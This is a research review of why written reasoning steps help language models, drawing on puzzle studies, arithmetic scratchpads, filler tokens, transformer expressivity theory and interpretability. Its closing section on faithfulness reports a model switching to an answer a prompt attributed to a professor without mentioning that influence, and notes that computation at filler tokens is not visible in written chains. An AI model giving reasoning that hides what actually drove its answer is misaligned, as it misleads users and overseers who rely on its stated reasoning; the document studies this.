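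*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Anthropic's Claude Opus largely wrote, objects that the tests didn't separate reasoning from the ability to write out long answers, and that some puzzles were impossible. Both objections were partly right. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, which don't fit into 64,000 tokens if each move takes several tokens. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed these River Crossing puzzles and all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

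The main result still holds after these corrections. Reasoning models began to fail at the Tower of Hanoi with seven or eight disks. Those solutions take 127 and 255 moves, which fit easily within the limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40.

Compounding errors could explain much of this. At 99% accuracy per move, a model solves 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and almost none with ten. A steady error rate can look like a sudden collapse because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a test in which models wrote out the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks labelled randomly so that a memorised solution was no use. Accuracy fell with the number of moves much as it would if small random errors accumulated. Shojaee and colleagues reply that DeepSeek-R1 still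 collapsed when it always chose the most probable token. This rules out random sampling as the cause, but a model can make small mistakes without random sampling.

River Crossing is harder to explain this way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and usually went wrong after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few solutions to copy. The fourth view predicts this pattern. But River Crossing also requires a search for moves that break no rule, while the Tower of Hanoi follows a simple repeating procedure, so a lack of examples may not fully explain the failure. The study tested models from early 2025. GPT-5.2 later succeeded with stacked blocks, but that is only one of the four puzzles.

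## What multi-digit arithmetic and program tracing show about the four views

The four views lead to different predictions about experiments that change the steps, the model or the training data. The table gives a simple version of each.

| Change | Serial computation | Linked facts | Easier learning | Familiar form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens replace the steps | Little help, because they carry no results forward | No help | No help | No help unless training included them |
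| The model has more layers | It needs fewer written steps | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Relevant facts appear together in training | Steps still help | Steps stop helping | Steps still help | No clear prediction |
| The steps contain errors | The gain disappears | The gain disappears | Learning takes more examples | Little harm if the form is intact |
| Problems are longer than in training | Steps help if the chain can grow | Steps help if the model knows every link | Steps help if each one stays equally simple | Steps fail |

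Arithmetic is a good test of these predictions because the correct procedure is simple and familiar. A program can generate any number of problems with correct steps and check every line that a model writes. Researchers can raise the difficulty one digit at a time. A model is also unlikely to have memorised the answers for larger numbers, since there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers to multiply. Predicting what a computer program will do has most of the same advantages, because running the program gives the correct value of every variable after every line.

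### Scratchpads for sums, polynomials and programs

The scratchpad for 29 + 57 in *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) follows the method children learn at school, with C standing for the carry.

| Line in the scratchpad | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0 | The problem, with nothing carried yet |
| 2 + 5 , 6 C: 1 | 9 + 7 = 16, so write 6 and carry 1 |
| , 8 6 C: 0 | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, so write 8 and carry 0 |
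| 0 8 6 | The complete sum |

The researchers fine-tuned pretrained models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of numbers with one to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad could solve new sums of the same lengths, while models trained on answers alone failed at every size. On numbers with nine or ten digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while larger scratchpad models did better than smaller ones. This counts against a strict version of the fourth view, although ten-digit numbers are not much longer than the eight-digit numbers used in training.

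The scratchpad models also had an advantage in training, because their training examples included every carry. To test whether this explained the gain, Nye and colleagues took models that had learned with a scratchpad and trained them further to give only the sum. This brought no significant benefit over training on answers from the start, which suggests that the model needs the steps in its context when it answers.

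They also tested polynomials. To evaluate −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1 with a scratchpad, the model writes the value of each term (−7, 7 and 5) and then the total. With four worked examples in the prompt, a model with 137 billion parameters solved 8.8% of such problems directly and 20.1% with a scratchpad. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters solved 31.8% directly and 50.7% with a scratchpad. A single scratchpad line can still require both a cube and a multiplication, as in 4 × 6³, which may be why so many answers were still wrong.

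In program tracing, the model writes each line of code in the order it is executed, followed by the current values of the variables. One test program sets a counter to 2, then repeatedly doubles its input and lowers the counter by 1 until the counter reaches 0. For an input of 8, the trace shows 16 with the counter at 1, then 32 with the counter at 0, and the answer is 32. On 200 artificial programs like this one, tracing raised the accuracy of the fine-tuned 137-billion-parameter model from 20% to 41.5%.

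The results were less clear for programs written by people. Each task consisted of a program and three inputs, and the model solved the task only if it got all three outputs right. The table shows percentages for 212 test tasks.

| Training data | Tasks: direct | Tasks: traced | Single inputs: direct | Single inputs: traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 374 tasks | 10.3 | 5.1 | 22.0 | 24.6 |
| With about 17,000 programs that the model wrote | 5.1 | 17.3 | 12.3 | 35.5 |
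| With two more large collections of code | – | 26.6 | – | 46.0 |

With 374 training tasks, the model solved half as many tasks with tracing as without it, although it got slightly more individual inputs right. On the third view, steps reduce the number of examples a model needs, but a model must first learn to write the steps. After training on this small dataset, the model traced all three inputs perfectly in 0.9% of tasks. More data helped tracing a great deal but made direct answers worse, for reasons that aren't clear.

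### Digit order and the format of the steps

The sum of 4,444 and 5,555 is 9,999, but adding 1 to the first number changes the sum to 10,000. A model that writes the leading digit first therefore has to work out all the carries before it writes anything. If it writes the last digit first, it needs only two digits and one carry at a time. It can recover the carry from the column it has just finished, so the digits it has written serve partly as a scratchpad. In 128 + 367, for example, the last column contains 8 and 7 and the model has written 5, so the carry must be 1.

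In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a six-layer transformer with 10.6 million parameters from scratch to add numbers of up to three digits. When the model wrote the digits of each sum in the normal order, its accuracy levelled off at slightly over 85%, even with 10,000 training examples. When it wrote them in reverse order, it reached near-perfect accuracy with a few thousand examples. When it first wrote the digit and carry for each column, 2,000 examples were enough, and a more detailed scratchpad reduced this to 1,000.

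These results support the third view. The model had no pretraining, so it can't have drawn on worked solutions from the web. The detailed format needs fewer examples but not necessarily less text, because each example is many times longer. For numbers of up to ten digits, the normal order required more examples with each added digit, while the other formats needed about the same number regardless of length.

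Intermediate steps help only if each one is easy for the model. Lee and colleagues tried two scratchpads for subtraction. One subtracted column by column and corrected the result at the end if it was negative. The other first decided which number was larger, and it did considerably worse, mostly because the model got that decision wrong.

*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a similar problem with multiplication. A model of the same size split 983 × 43 into products such as 900 × 40 = 36,000, then had to add them all in one step. It answered 43,992 instead of 42,269, and its accuracy on multi-digit multiplication was 0%. The paper attributes the failure to too few layers. But constant-depth circuits can add a list of numbers, so it is at least as plausible that the model had enough layers and failed to learn how to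 do the addition.

Lee and colleagues also trained models on scratchpads with random digits or carries but correct final sums. These models needed more examples than those trained on correct steps, but with enough data they still learned to add perfectly. Correct steps therefore made learning faster, as the third view predicts, but weren't essential for such a simple task. The model that wrote sums in the normal order without steps never reached 100% accuracy, so even random steps may have helped a little, perhaps through the extra forward passes.

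None of this gave the models a general method of addition. They struggled with numbers longer than those in training, and even with a length in the middle of the range if the training data left it out. These results match the fourth view better than those of Nye and colleagues do, though Nye's models were mostly larger and had been pretrained. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), small transformers learning to add four numbers picked up the digits in a non-human order, whether they wrote the sum in the usual order or in reverse.

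### Why the middle digits of a product are hard

Multiplication has more steps than addition, and the steps depend more on one another. In 47 × 86, each column adds up one or more products of single digits, called partial products, and any carry from the column to its right.

| Column | Partial products | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
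| Tens | 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 = 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 8 = 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Thousands | – | 4 | 4 | 4 | – |

The product of 47 and 86 is 4,042. The tens digit depends on three partial products, and the hundreds digit depends on all four. Changing 86 to 85 gives 3,995, which differs in every digit.

For longer numbers, let a₀ and b₀ be the last digits of the two factors, a₁ and b₁ the digits before them, and so on. Column k has the total

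tₖ = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁

where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the previous column. The digit is tₖ mod 10, and the new carry rₖ is tₖ divided by 10 and rounded down. With two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten partial products. Carries can be as high as 35, whereas adding two numbers never produces a carry above 1.

### Learning to multiply without written steps

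Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained a model to do all this without writing any steps. They first trained it to write the full working. They then removed the steps from the training examples a few tokens at a time, from the start of the chain, until only the question and answer were left. The table shows the percentage of products that GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, got right.

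| Training | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With steps, which the model also writes when tested | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Answers only | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps removed gradually | 100 | 95 | 95 | 99 |

For nine-digit numbers, the written steps take about 246 tokens, and the model that skipped them was 11 times faster. An earlier method, from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained a second model to predict the internal states of a model that writes out the steps. This method reached 97% accuracy on four-digit numbers but only 10% on five-digit ones.

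These results seem to contradict those of Nye and colleagues, who found no benefit from training with a scratchpad first. A likely reason is that Nye and colleagues removed all the steps at once. In Deng and colleagues' tests on seven-digit numbers, even removing 16 tokens per pass through the data gave worse results than removing 8. The two studies also used different tasks and models, so their results aren't directly comparable.

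Gradually removing the written steps during training has limits. GPT-2 Small still needed some of the written steps for arithmetic on eleven-digit numbers. Mistral 7B solved 68% of GSM8K word problems with written steps, 51% after gradual removal, and 38% when trained only on answers.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, investigated why training on answers alone fails. They trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. When intermediate steps were gradually removed during training, the model reached 100% accuracy. When it was trained only on answers, it got about 1% of the products right, although about 81% of the individual digits were correct. The answers-only model quickly learned the first digit and the last two, and later the third from the right. It never learned the four middle digits, even though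 the training signal by then came only from them. A 12-layer model failed in the same way.

Bai and colleagues then trained the two-layer model on answers again, but added a penalty that pushed two of its attention heads to represent the column total tₖ before each digit. The model reached 99% accuracy with no written steps at any stage.

The successful and unsuccessful two-layer models had the same design, and neither wrote any steps when tested. Weights that can multiply four-digit numbers without written steps therefore exist, but ordinary training failed to find them. Multiplication is also in TC0, so the theorems on transformers give no reason to expect failure even as the numbers grow, although membership in TC0 doesn't guarantee that a particular transformer can multiply. Failure at a fixed size is thus evidence of a problem with learning, as in the third view, and can't by itself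 show a lack of expressivity.

The other views fit less well. If the model had lacked depth, 12 layers should have done better than two. The second view doesn't explain the failure either, because every training example put all eight input digits right next to the answer. A middle digit is probably hard to learn for much the same reason that the parity of hidden bits is, which is that partial success is not rewarded.

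Ordinary training doesn't always fail. Deng and colleagues cite results for MathGLM, a family of arithmetic models. Without steps, these models got 80% of four-digit products right with 100 million parameters and 95% with 2 billion. How the numbers are written also matters. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on answers alone and raised its accuracy from 1% to 89% by putting a space between digits. Two other runs with spaces reached 80% and 78%, but the figure without spaces comes from a single run.

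Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the space lets the model prepare the next digit without also having to represent the last one. But the space also adds a forward pass before each digit, which could explain the result too, and they did not test the two explanations separately. The spaces are in effect filler tokens, so this may be a case where filler tokens help a model trained with them.

Zichao Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that multiplication is difficult because the digits are written in a line. Wei arranged the partial products of two binary numbers in a grid, where every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the rule for these steps from numbers of two to six bits. It multiplied 4,096-bit numbers without error by applying the rule about 4,100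 times.

The network's generalisation to new lengths is impressive, but the setup made the task much easier, because the grid already contained all the partial products and training supplied the correct next state at every step. A transformer with the same grid and training also learned the individual steps perfectly, but failed when it had to repeat them on larger grids.

### How models calculate internally

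Bai and colleagues examined how their successful model multiplies. Heads in the first layer each attend to a pair of digits and store information about their product at an earlier token. The second layer collects the products needed to compute the next digit. The model represents the ten digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagonal face and the odd digits on the other.

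In Satariyan and colleagues' model, the internal state at the space before a digit lies on a ring, and its position on the ring corresponds to the carry. To check whether the model uses this state, they replaced it with the state from another problem with the same sum of partial products in that column but a different carry. In one column, this changed the digit to match the new carry in up to 84% of cases. The state might hold the column total instead of the carry, since this test doesn't distinguish between them. Most of the model's remaining errors were off by one, which is consistent with a slightly wrong carry.

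Large models that have learned arithmetic from ordinary text seem to work differently. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, summarise several studies which found that these models represent numbers partly through repeating patterns, like a clock hand that shows the hour but not the day. Some components estimate the size of a result, and others compute its remainder after division by a small number. For 47 + 28, knowing that the sum is in the seventies and ends in 5 is enough to get 75.

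Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic using a collection of rules of thumb. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) describes these as several flawed mechanisms that each make the right answer somewhat more likely. Such methods can be reliable for short numbers and still fail on long ones. If models work this way, written steps would help by splitting one long calculation into many short ones that the model already does well.

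The errors of small models fit this picture to some extent. When Qwen3.5-2B multiplied without intermediate steps, its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. But similar models from Google and Meta did not show this odd-even pattern.

### Arithmetic without steps in 2026

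Small models are still poor at mental multiplication. Bolton and colleagues tested five of them on about 17,000 problems, ranging from one-digit numbers to a three-digit number times a four-digit number, and the best model solved 60.8%. Qwen3.5-2B solved 26.5% of the problems with two three-digit numbers.

Frontier models are much better, at least with short numbers. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without reasoning tokens, and the model scored 100% on 500 arithmetic questions. Each answer was a single token, so none can have been a long product. The model also scored 98% on test case prediction, a software benchmark, but only 20% on a benchmark about hashes, which scramble data through a series of operations.

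The frontier models of 2025 struggled even to add long numbers. Bie and colleagues asked models to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write just the answer. Reasoning models could still work through the sum before answering, but accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew. Most of the errors came from shifting one number relative to the other or from mishandling a carry in a column that added up to 9 or 10. The carry errors were largely independent, so the chance of a correct sum fell exponentially with the number of such columns. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, because its tokens group digits in threes.

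Language models that write out steps have quickly become better at multiplication. Deng and colleagues report that GPT-4 solved 77% of four-digit products with steps but none of the nine-digit ones. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all seven products right in all five attempts when allowed to write steps in *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test by sanand0 (2025, updated June 2026). The largest was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, which no model in the test had solved a year earlier.

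## Whether the content of the steps matters or only the number of tokens

Filler tokens, such as rows of dots, give a model the extra positions of a chain of thought without its meaning. Comparing filler with written steps helps show how much of the benefit comes from extra computation alone.

### How a meaningless token can help

Adding ten dots after a question gives the model ten more positions at which to compute. The model could multiply two of the question's numbers at one dot and add two others at the next, and attention could carry both results to the position that produces the answer. The dots are identical, but the model also receives information about their positions, so it can do a different computation at each one.

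Filler dots and written steps both let a model do more operations in parallel, but only written steps can return a result to the first layer. In a model with L layers, M dots therefore still allow only about L operations in a row. M written steps allow about M × L, as Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) point out in *Think before you speak*.

### Models trained to use filler

Replacing reasoning steps with dots had no effect on LaMDA's performance in 2022, and Lanham and colleagues got a similar result with a later model in 2023. Goyal and colleagues suspected that models need training to use the extra tokens. They pretrained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters on web text with a special "pause" token in a tenth of the positions, then fine-tuned them on nine tasks with 10 or 50 pause tokens before each answer.

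The larger model beat an ordinary one on eight of the nine tasks. The share of exactly correct answers rose by 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage, and by 8 points on a set of commonsense questions. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. Adding pauses only during fine-tuning gave smaller gains on fewer tasks and made GSM8K slightly worse. This pattern may arise because searching a passage is easier to do in parallel than solving a word problem, but the tasks also differ in other ways.

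*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) uses 3SUM, a task that suits parallel work. The input is a list of short strings of digits, and the model has to decide whether any three add up to a multiple of 10 in every digit position. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, since 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. At one dot, the model can add 75 and 22 digit by digit to get 97 in one layer and look for a matching 13 in the next. It can check the other pairs at other dots at the same time.

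On inputs of 12 three-digit strings, a four-layer model with 34 million parameters reached 100% accuracy with filler dots, but only 66%, close to guessing, without them, even after five times as many training steps. In a second task, the model counted matching pairs among numbers disguised by a rule revealed only at the end of the input. The best run scored 78.7% without filler dots, 93.6% with them and 95.1% with written steps.

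The models learned to use dots only when they also trained on examples that contained the sums of all the pairs in place of the dots. These made up half of the 3SUM training examples. Models that trained on dots alone did no better than models without dots. Written examples of a serial method, in which later steps depended on earlier ones, didn't teach the models to use dots either. Pfau and colleagues therefore doubted that ordinary worked solutions would teach models to use dots.

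### What padding adds in theory

Adding a polynomial number of filler tokens makes the circuit that simulates a transformer wider but no deeper, so the transformer can still solve only problems in TC0. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that for every problem in TC0, some transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many filler tokens solves it, at least with the idealised attention of their earlier work.

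The proof expresses each problem as a logical formula with k variables that stand for positions in an input of length n. The transformer gets nᵏ filler tokens, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables, and each layer evaluates one level of the formula for all assignments at once. 3SUM has three variables because the task is to decide whether suitable positions i, j and k exist, so this method would use 12³ = 1,728 tokens for 12 strings. Pfau and colleagues needed only about n² tokens, because attention can search for the third string.

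Merrill and Sabharwal also let the model repeat a block of layers. If the number of repeats grows in proportion to log n, padded transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC1, the class that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. One of these problems is tracking five objects through n shuffles. A fixed-depth transformer can't solve it with any polynomial number of dots unless TC0 equals NC1.

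London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that transformers whose internal numbers have constant precision can solve only some of the problems in AC0 without filler, but can solve all of them with it. This version of the result allows different weights for each input length. No one has proved that filler lets transformers solve more problems at logarithmic precision. London and Kanade also showed that filler can't always replace layers. For any number of layers, a deeper constant-precision transformer can solve problems that the shallower one can't, even with any polynomial number of filler tokens.

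In London and Kanade's experiment, a two-layer transformer had to find the parity of a whole string. Without pauses, its accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits, but with one pause per bit it did well on much longer strings. The models learned nothing from the final answers alone, so London and Kanade added hints during training. The model with pauses learned from its hints to output, at the pauses, whether the string had at least one 1, at least two, and so on, which is the parallel method of computing parity. The model without pauses learned running parities from its hints. The different hints may therefore explain part of the difference in accuracy.

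### Gains without special training

More recent large models benefit from filler without being trained to use it. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) told models to answer immediately and inserted either a count such as "1 2 3" or extra copies of the problem before the answer. One test set contained generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, and the other contained 907 fairly easy competition problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

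| Model | Arithmetic: direct | Filler | Repeated problem | Competition: direct | Filler | Repeated problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 | 28.2 | 30.4 | 29.8 |
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 14.2 | 14.3 | 19.2 | 18.4 | 19.1 |

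The wording of the prompt doesn't explain the gain. When Greenblatt told Opus 4.5 that filler would follow the competition problems but included none, the model scored 45.8%, about the same as without that statement. When the prompt called the filler numbers "distractor tokens", it scored 51.1%. Filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score from 53.2% to 31.8%. In weaker models, repeating the problem tended to work better than filler. This may be because tokens in the second copy can attend to the whole problem, while tokens in the first copy can't attend to words that come later.

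Greenblatt cautions that the extra tokens may help only with arithmetic, even on the competition problems. Many of those problems involve several steps in a row, but filler could help with them without adding depth. If extra positions let a model do a step in three layers instead of six, it can fit more steps into the same number of layers.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found similarly uneven gains in 13 models. Counting to 100 raised DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy on products of four-digit numbers from 70.6% to 77.9% but didn't help it with nested arithmetic. They also varied the filler's position. On four-digit multiplication, Opus 4.5 scored 71.8% without filler, 80.7% with the word "pause" repeated after the question, and 73.4% with it repeated before the question. The model can't work on a question at positions that come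 before it, so this result supports the idea that the model uses the extra positions to compute.

Filler tokens can change a model's score without helping it process the question. Using a counting sequence as filler raised Qwen3-235B's multiplication score from 57.3% to 60.9% when the prompt contained no solved examples. The score was still 60.7% when the filler couldn't attend to any earlier text, including the question. This small gain must have come from something other than processing the question in the filler tokens, such as a change in how the model distributes its attention. In Qwen3.5-397B, using a list of animals as filler lowered accuracy from 90.6% to zero because the model stopped answering in the required format.

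### What happens at the dots

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined the internal states of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They chose four tasks with clear intermediate results:

- **One fact:** add a given number to a fact, such as the age at which Mozart died.
- **Two facts:** add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon.
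- **Letters:** give a letter of a name that the model has to recall, such as the last letter of the capital of Haryana.
- **Equations:** follow a chain of definitions among irrelevant ones. For example, bec is 50, cad is 2 × bec − 21, and the question asks for 2 × cad − 29.

The prompt included five solved examples with filler. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without filler and with the best filler reported.

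| Task | DeepSeek V3: direct | Filler | Kimi K2: direct | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 54 | 72 | – | – |
| Two facts | 21 | 24 | 27 | 36 |
| Letters | 61 | 70 | 69 | 75 |
| Equations | 31 | 61 | 18 | 36 |

Kimi K2 was tested on a slightly easier set of equations. Filler corrected about 9% of DeepSeek V3's answers on the two-fact task but made others wrong, so the net gain was small. Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet worked about equally well on the one-fact task, while scrambled sequences gave a smaller gain. Filler also helped the reasoning model Kimi K2.5 when it had to answer without reasoning, raising its score on equations from 31% to 46%.

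Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the models compute at the dots. This method converts the internal state at any layer into token probabilities by treating it as if it came from the last layer. On the two-fact task, the first number was easiest to read at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the answer was correct, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the answer was wrong, both numbers were usually readable but the sum was missing, so the model had found the facts but failed to add them.

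A number that can be read from the dots may not affect the answer, so Brauer and colleagues took what DeepSeek V3 had stored at the dots for one problem and inserted it at the dots of another. On one-fact problems with the same number to add, this moved the first problem's answer from a typical rank of 96th among the model's predictions to 11th, and made it the top prediction in 13% of cases. On equations, the first problem's answer rose from 236th to 15th, but the model gave that answer only 6% of the time. What the model stores at the dots therefore influences the answer but usually doesn't determine it.

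The equations also allowed a direct comparison of filler with written steps. In the example above, the chain of values is 50, 100, 79, 158, 129. When DeepSeek V3 answered directly, values like these became readable at the answer position, with earlier values in lower layers and later ones in higher layers. With 25 dots, the values became readable in the same layer order, but spread across the dots. When the model wrote its steps, each value became readable just before the position where the model wrote it.

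The filler computation therefore looks like a single pass with more room, as the theory suggests. The evidence is a visual comparison of averages over 500 problems per condition, on one task and one model. The logit lens also misses anything the model doesn't represent in a form close to its output tokens. It is unclear why the extra room helps so much with equations. DeepSeek V3 gained almost nothing on Greenblatt's arithmetic, perhaps because those expressions need more operations than the four in each chain of equations.

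### How much of the benefit extra tokens explain

Three of the tests include both filler and written steps, so the gain from filler can be expressed as a share of the gain from written steps.

| Test | Direct | Filler | Written steps | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM, small trained model | 66 | 100 | 100 | All |
| Disguised pairs, small trained model | 78.7 | 93.6 | 95.1 | 91% |
| Competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 90.6 | 13% |

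Brauer and colleagues don't report accuracy with written steps, but if written steps solved every problem, filler would account for 43% of DeepSeek V3's gain on equations and 4% of its gain on two-fact problems. Extra tokens can thus explain most of the benefit of written steps on parallel tasks that a model has been suitably trained for, and a substantial part of it on short calculations. They explain little of the benefit on competition problems, and they explained none of LaMDA's gain on word problems.

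None of the four views predicts a benefit from width. The first comes closest, because it explains why filler is usually much less effective than written steps. The simple version of the fourth view predicts that filler should help only if training included it. That doesn't fit the results for recent models, unless their training text happened to contain something similar.

### Separating width from depth

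Filler tokens and written steps differ in both meaning and depth, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. A better experiment would also include models that repeat their layers, which adds depth without adding tokens. It would need one task that mainly requires width, such as 3SUM with more and more strings, and one that mainly requires depth, such as repeated squaring with suitably chosen large numbers.

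If the theory describes trained models well, filler tokens should let them handle more strings in 3SUM but hardly any more squarings. Repeating the layers a few times should let them handle more squarings but hardly any more strings, and written steps should help with both. If repeated layers matched written steps on squaring, depth would explain the benefit of written steps on that task. If written steps still did much better, their form or their effect on learning would have to explain the remaining advantage.

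Training could easily distort the comparison, since the models of Pfau and colleagues failed to use dots unless they were trained on examples of a parallel method. All the models would therefore need to learn from the same intermediate results, even the models that can't write them down. They should also solve small versions of both tasks first, so that a later failure is more likely to come from too little width or depth than from not having learned the operation.

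## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, asked a model which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. It correctly answered Mississippian. When the prompt added that a Stanford professor thought the answer was Hohokam, the model said in one response that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds and chose Hohokam, without mentioning the professor.

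This chain clearly leaves out something that influenced the answer. It is less clear whether the sentence about temple mounds helped produce the answer, or whether the model would have chosen Hohokam without writing it. Researchers often use the word "faithfulness" for both questions. The second matters more for explaining why steps improve performance, because a step can't improve an answer that doesn't depend on it.

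### Cutting, corrupting and rewording a chain

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this on a chatbot model with 175 billion parameters. They collected 100 chains for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. The chains were short, at four sentences on average. The researchers then changed them in several ways:

- **Cutting:** they removed everything after a certain sentence and asked for the answer at once.
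- **Adding a mistake:** a second model rewrote one sentence with an error in it, and the first model continued from there.
- **Paraphrasing:** a model that couldn't see the question reworded the start of the chain, and the first model continued from there.

The answer clearly depended on the written steps in a problem where 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four. In its original chain, the model multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2%. When the 24% in the chain was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and picked 4.67%.

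The first two columns of the table show roughly what percentage of answers changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the chain or added a mistake. AQuA consists of algebra word problems, LogiQA of logic questions from a civil service exam, and ARC of school science questions.

| Test | Chain cut | Mistake added | Accuracy: direct | Accuracy: with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 44 | 52 | 28 | 43 |
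| LogiQA | 26 | 31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU | 12 | 21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag | 12 | 23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA | 11 | 20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA | 7 | 15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge | 5 | 11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy | 2 | 7 | 96 | 96 |

Writing out a chain of reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on OpenBookQA and the two ARC tests. The steps can also change answers without improving them. LogiQA answers depended on the chain more than those on any other test except AQuA, yet the chain raised LogiQA accuracy by only one point, and it lowered HellaSwag accuracy by about five.

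Paraphrasing hardly affected accuracy, so the benefit didn't come from the exact wording.

Larger models depended less on their written steps. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little or nothing from the steps. Lanham and colleagues then varied the difficulty using addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers. Reasoning changed the answer more often on harder sums and less often in larger models.

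These tests can understate or overstate how much a model relies on the reasoning in its steps. If a model can reach the same answer with or without the steps, removing them won't change the answer, even if the model normally uses them. If the answer does change, the model may only have been copying a result from the text. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models ready-made solutions to GSM8K problems. Corrupting the last third of each solution lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model by 76 points. When Garcia first removed the line that stated the final answer, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

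Garcia also attached a wrong final answer to correct reasoning. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, but a model with 32 billion did so in about 1%. Such copying is less of a problem in the test by Lanham and colleagues, because after a mistake was added, their model had to continue the reasoning and work out a final answer itself.

### Sentences that change the outcome

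Cutting a chain short can also miss important steps, as *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) found with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counted four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, giving 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the right answer is 19. In its 13th sentence, the model switched to converting the number to decimal as a check. It got 419,430, calculated that this takes 19 binary digits, and eventually found its mistake.

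When the researchers stopped the model right after the 13th sentence, it still got the answer wrong because it hadn't done the conversion yet. To measure the sentence's effect on the final answer, they had the model finish the chain 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, they counted only the runs in which the model wrote something with a different meaning in the sentence's place. The sentence greatly raised the chance of a correct answer.

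In 20 reasoning chains for ten hard mathematics problems, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the most influence. Sentences that carried out a calculation had less influence, probably because an earlier plan had already made the calculation almost certain.

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, used a similar method to track progress towards the right answer. They define the potential of a partial chain as the probability that the model will answer correctly if it continues from there:

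pot(c; x) = P(final answer is correct | question x, partial chain c)

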